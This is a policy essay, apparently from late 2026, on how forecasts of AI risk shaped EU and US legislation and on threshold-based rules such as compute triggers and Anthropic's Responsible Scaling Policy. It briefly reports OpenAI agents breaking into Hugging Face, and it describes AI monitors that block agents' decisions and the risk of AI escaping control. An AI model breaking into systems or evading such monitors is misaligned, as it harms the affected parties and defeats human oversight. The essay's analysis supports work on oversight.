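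Before Hinton spoke, Ursula von der Leyen had already said on her way in that the leaders would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reported. Most of the leaders had come to talk about catching up with the US and China, according to Freedom Bunker, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, was there to advise them on how to do it.

Nobody had expected major decisions from the informal meeting, and its public results were mainly about investment. Von der Leyen said that the EU needed at least €500 billion for technological independence and that it was mobilising around €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres, The Brussels Times reported. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), Estonia and Finland wanted a joint EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Such a system would be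 useful whether AI timelines are short or long.

Hinton may have influenced how leaders talked about safety. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that he wants developers to prove to an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, and that he had compared this to the approval of medicines in an earlier interview with El País. Von der Leyen made the same comparison after the meeting. But the comparison is common, and Hassett had also made it in May, so she may not have got it from Hinton.

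The EU leaders' timetable fits Hinton's old forecast of ten years better than his new one of 18 months. Their next discussion of AI, in February, comes twelve weeks later. That is a normal interval for the EU, but it is about 15% of 18 months, compared with about 2% of ten years.

### Congress after the warnings

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Their warning drew a wider reaction in Washington than any other. Lawmakers who seldom spoke about AI demanded rules, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

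The dates show that little of the legislation itself came from those warnings. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They later split it up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. On the same day, two other House members introduced a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

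California also enacted the first state law on independent AI auditors in the week Coxon resigned. But the legislature had passed the bill before his warning, since its session finishes at the end of August. OpenAI announced its support for the bill at about the time Newsom's office said he had signed it.

The warnings did not speed Congress up much. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said legislators couldn't rush AI laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte told a conference, "It is a frustratingly slow process." Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

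The election on 3 November changed the prospects for AI legislation more than any forecast had. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters named AI and data centers as an important reason for voting as they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of superintelligence and how many of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many were thinking of electricity bills.

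Some Democrats then used scientists' forecasts to demand immediate action. Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. After Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Ansari replied that "it can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's concerns and asked, according to Common Dreams, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?"

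Sanders had adopted this position before he heard those forecasts. He and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Christiano's lectures. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. The November warnings let him cite better-known people in support of a bill he had already written. Earlier forecasts may have shaped his reasons, though. In October 2025 he was worried about Musk's claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs.

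Ansari's case is harder to judge. Her words show that Wang's post prompted her statement, but not what she would have supported without it.

The METR report on Anthropic, published two days after the election, had no clear official result by early December. The closest candidate is a change to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give no sign that METR's report prompted this. Senator Maria Cantwell and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed had also put recursive self-improvement into their own proposals, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking about it since the summer. METR's finding would support the change, but the timing alone can't show that the finding caused it.

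By 4 December, lawmakers hadn't agreed on what an AI law should contain or whether it should override state rules. That week, Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable started an advertising campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress enough time to write a good law. His argument relies as much on legislation being slow as on AI advancing quickly, and the history of the FRONTIER Act supports the point about legislation.

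Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. To override him, the bill's supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They won't win those votes with a forecast that persuades only people who already favour regulation.

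The AI measure most likely to pass before January would tighten limits on chip exports to China. Leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and Amodei supports them too.

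## Can a rule be made to depend on a forecast or a capability measurement?

Legislators who can't agree on when dangerous AI will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder by mid-2028, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI in 2050. Both could support a law that takes effect only when a model passes a certain test, because Kokotajlo would expect to need it soon and the median expert would expect it to have no effect for decades. Even Yann LeCun's remark that debate was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat sets a capability condition, as such a law would, but he named no test for it and no consequence for meeting it.

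Anthropic has had a policy based on capability thresholds since 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside summary, calls the policy's promises "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

### What a conditional rule has to settle in advance

A conditional rule needs a capability, a test for it, a safety margin, a required response and someone who decides whether the condition holds. Here is an invented example:

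> If an independent evaluator finds that a frontier model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, its developer must meet a named security standard before training a more capable model. The regulator bases its decision on the evaluator's report.

Suppose that the real worry is a model with a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. The trigger is lower because safeguards take time to build. If evaluators test every three months and the safeguards take six months, a model that crosses the line just after a test could leave the developer unprotected for nine months (about 274 days). With a doubling time of d days, the horizon grows over that period by a factor of

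2^(274/d)

The trigger can be no higher than 160 hours divided by that number. The three doubling times METR published in January 2026 give very different limits.

| Doubling time | Growth over nine months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 4.3 times | 38 hours |
| 196 days | 2.6 times | 61 hours |

The 40-hour trigger is early enough only on the slowest trend. People who disagree about dates can support the same conditional rule, but they still need a forecast of how fast AI will improve to choose its trigger, and they may disagree about that too. Nobody could have enforced any of the three triggers with confidence in mid-2026, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task list it was using then.

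### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead of capability measurements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives the developer extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Compute is easy to estimate before training starts. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would exceed it. Since developers can calculate this in advance, the Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the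 threshold.

A compute threshold has a weakness, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, so a model as capable as those California now covers could fall below even the EU's lower threshold. At fiftyfold a year, the top of their plausible range, it would take seven months. Training compute also excludes the compute a finished model uses to reason about a question, which can also change what the model can do.

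The EU partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is dangerous. Compute works better as a simple way to decide which developers have to test their models than as a measure of danger. SB 53 uses it roughly like that. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, including how they set and check their own capability thresholds.

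### Measured capability, and a duty to forecast

Company frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if it was far enough from the capability thresholds to need no further protection, or if it had crossed one after Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Capability thresholds address the danger more directly than an operation count, but they depend on a test that tracks the danger. As the trial with laboratory beginners showed, a model's knowledge of biology may not indicate how much it helps a user.

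The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires developers who sign its safety chapter to make forecasts. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories sort each risk into tiers and must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

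The estimate alone does not trigger any safeguard. Developers must also describe what protections each tier would require, so a regulator can use the forecast mainly to judge whether developers have enough time to build them. A developer could satisfy the wording with a range of one to ten years, which would be nearly useless for that purpose. But signatories review their frameworks at least once a year, so regulators will gradually collect forecasts that they can compare with what happened. Few forecasters in earlier disputes left records that were so easy to score.

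### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide in public whether it had crossed one of these thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets one for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

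The other is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which means two years of normal progress in one year. Normal progress is defined partly by the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would speed progress up further.

The answer depends on which estimate of the pace one uses.

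| Pace compared with before | Basis | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result among METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | No |
| 1.4 | Toby Ord's reading, which treats part of the rise as a one-off jump from a larger training run | No |
| 1.9 | METR's main benchmark estimate | Just short |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | Just short |
| 2.9 | Highest result among METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | Yes |

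Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range and adds that the estimate also falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Ord's figure appears in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, along with a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He says that benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

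METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a probability distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A rule that requires a best estimate of 2 would not apply yet, but one that requires only a one-in-three chance that the figure is above 2 would. Choosing between these rules is a disagreement about the safety margin, and better data might not settle it soon, because even a much narrower interval around 1.9 could include 2.

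The requirement about AI's role is also ambiguous. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the original pace, and AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. For AI by itself to double the pace, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times the original, assuming AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%. The phrase "substantial part" suggests that Anthropic doesn't require this. But Zinner reports that the policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which supports the stricter reading.

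### From "imminently" to "met" in eight days

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

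On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At the time, the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). Four days later, after reading METR's assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

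A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The finding of 10 November rests partly on a forecast, so Anthropic's policy has gone further than the EU Code in letting a forecast trigger a response.

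There is a good reason to allow this: benchmark scores show how fast research was moving when a company built the models, so a company that waits for the scores will always detect an acceleration late. Anthropic acknowledged in the November versions of its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. But it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or by when. Outsiders therefore have its conclusion but lack most of the details they would need to check it later. They can't get these details from METR, because the evidence that Anthropic had redacted includes forecasts for future models.

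### What crossing the line requires

The consequences of crossing a threshold are milder than the word suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, contrasts two kinds of commitment. If a model crosses the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping at least a specified set of protections, including filters on what the model will discuss and limits on who can use it. For the automated research threshold, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap.

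Zinner describes several of these plans. Anthropic would record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It would also do ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

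Some monitoring already exists. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Of more than a billion decisions it analysed that month, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Staff received about 50 high-priority cases a week. People therefore see very little of the activity directly, so the plan depends heavily on AI monitors that work.

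80,000 Hours expects Anthropic to build security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, but it is less clear that the company is obliged to. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from tougher recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans Zinner lists do not include a halt to training. The six-week delay that Dario Amodei announced at the end of November shows that Anthropic can do more than those plans require, but the delay was voluntary.

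### Rewriting the rule near the line

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. The current version uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which is harder to double. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April with what Anthropic called a "clearer definition" of the research threshold, which it said did not significantly change the substance. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, a week before the date on which the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models.

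There is a reasonable case for the new comparison, although its timing looks bad. Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry became about 1.95 times faster after April 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. Measured against the older average, that speedup could have accounted for nearly the whole doubling before the feedback loop had begun.

The weaker response is harder to defend as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as an improvement based on more than two years of experience. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. That is true, but it undermines the main attraction of a conditional rule. People who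 disagreed about dates accepted the condition because they thought the required response was settled.

SB 53 makes it somewhat harder for large developers to change their safety frameworks quietly. They must follow the frameworks they publish under the law, and although they may still change them, they must explain any material change within 30 days.

### Marking one's own work

Developers also choose the evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

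Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. Even if a test correctly detects a dangerous capability, a conditional rule gives little protection when the safeguard it requires has stopped working and nobody checks.

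The company's financial interests conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe that may welcome news that the threshold is near. But if crossing the threshold brought expensive duties, the company would have a reason to prefer the analysis that gives 1.97 to the one that gives 2.

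Some tests also stop distinguishing between models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, and the risk rating in the August report stayed at "low" but was given with less confidence than before. A model that fails a hard test is probably below the threshold. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer show that any of them is below it, and the company has to rely on surveys and judgment.

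A rule could deal with saturation in advance by presuming that a model has crossed the threshold until someone produces a test it fails. This would give developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. It would also shift the burden of proof to them, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does. A harmless model could then face heavy obligations because evaluators had no test hard enough for it to fail.

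### Outside evaluators, compulsory reports and audits

As an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic, METR could tell readers whether the company had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on what it removed. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore at least know that most of the strongest evidence is missing.

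The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to AP, METR takes no payment, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could invite a different one next time. A legal right of access would remove that worry. Sam McCandlish's objection that publishing the details would help rivals go faster would remain, though evaluators could give a regulator the full evidence in confidence. The regulator would then need staff who could understand it and keep it secret.

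Compulsory reporting of how much AI speeds up research would cover companies that don't let outsiders in, and OpenAI supports it. Anthropic has argued that all leading developers should publish comparable figures, and offers its own scale as an example. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it does the work fully autonomously. The 26% of research that Claude "leads" is at AL4. Business Today reports that Anthropic admits there is no standard method and that AI systems do some of the grading. Without a common method, a regulator would receive numbers as hard to compare as Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's 17%.

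Legislators could make each threshold matter less by increasing duties in steps, such as closer monitoring at 1.5 times the old pace and stronger security at twice the old pace. A company would then gain less by staying just under any one threshold. But there would be more thresholds to argue about, each with the same measurement error.

Audits under state law check whether a company does what its framework says. California's new law on independent auditors may help supply people to do this. Auditors could establish whether Anthropic records all critical development activity, because the records either exist or don't. They would struggle to judge compliance with the goals that GovAI quotes Anthropic as calling "ambitious but achievable", since a company can pursue such a goal for years without reaching it and still say it has complied.
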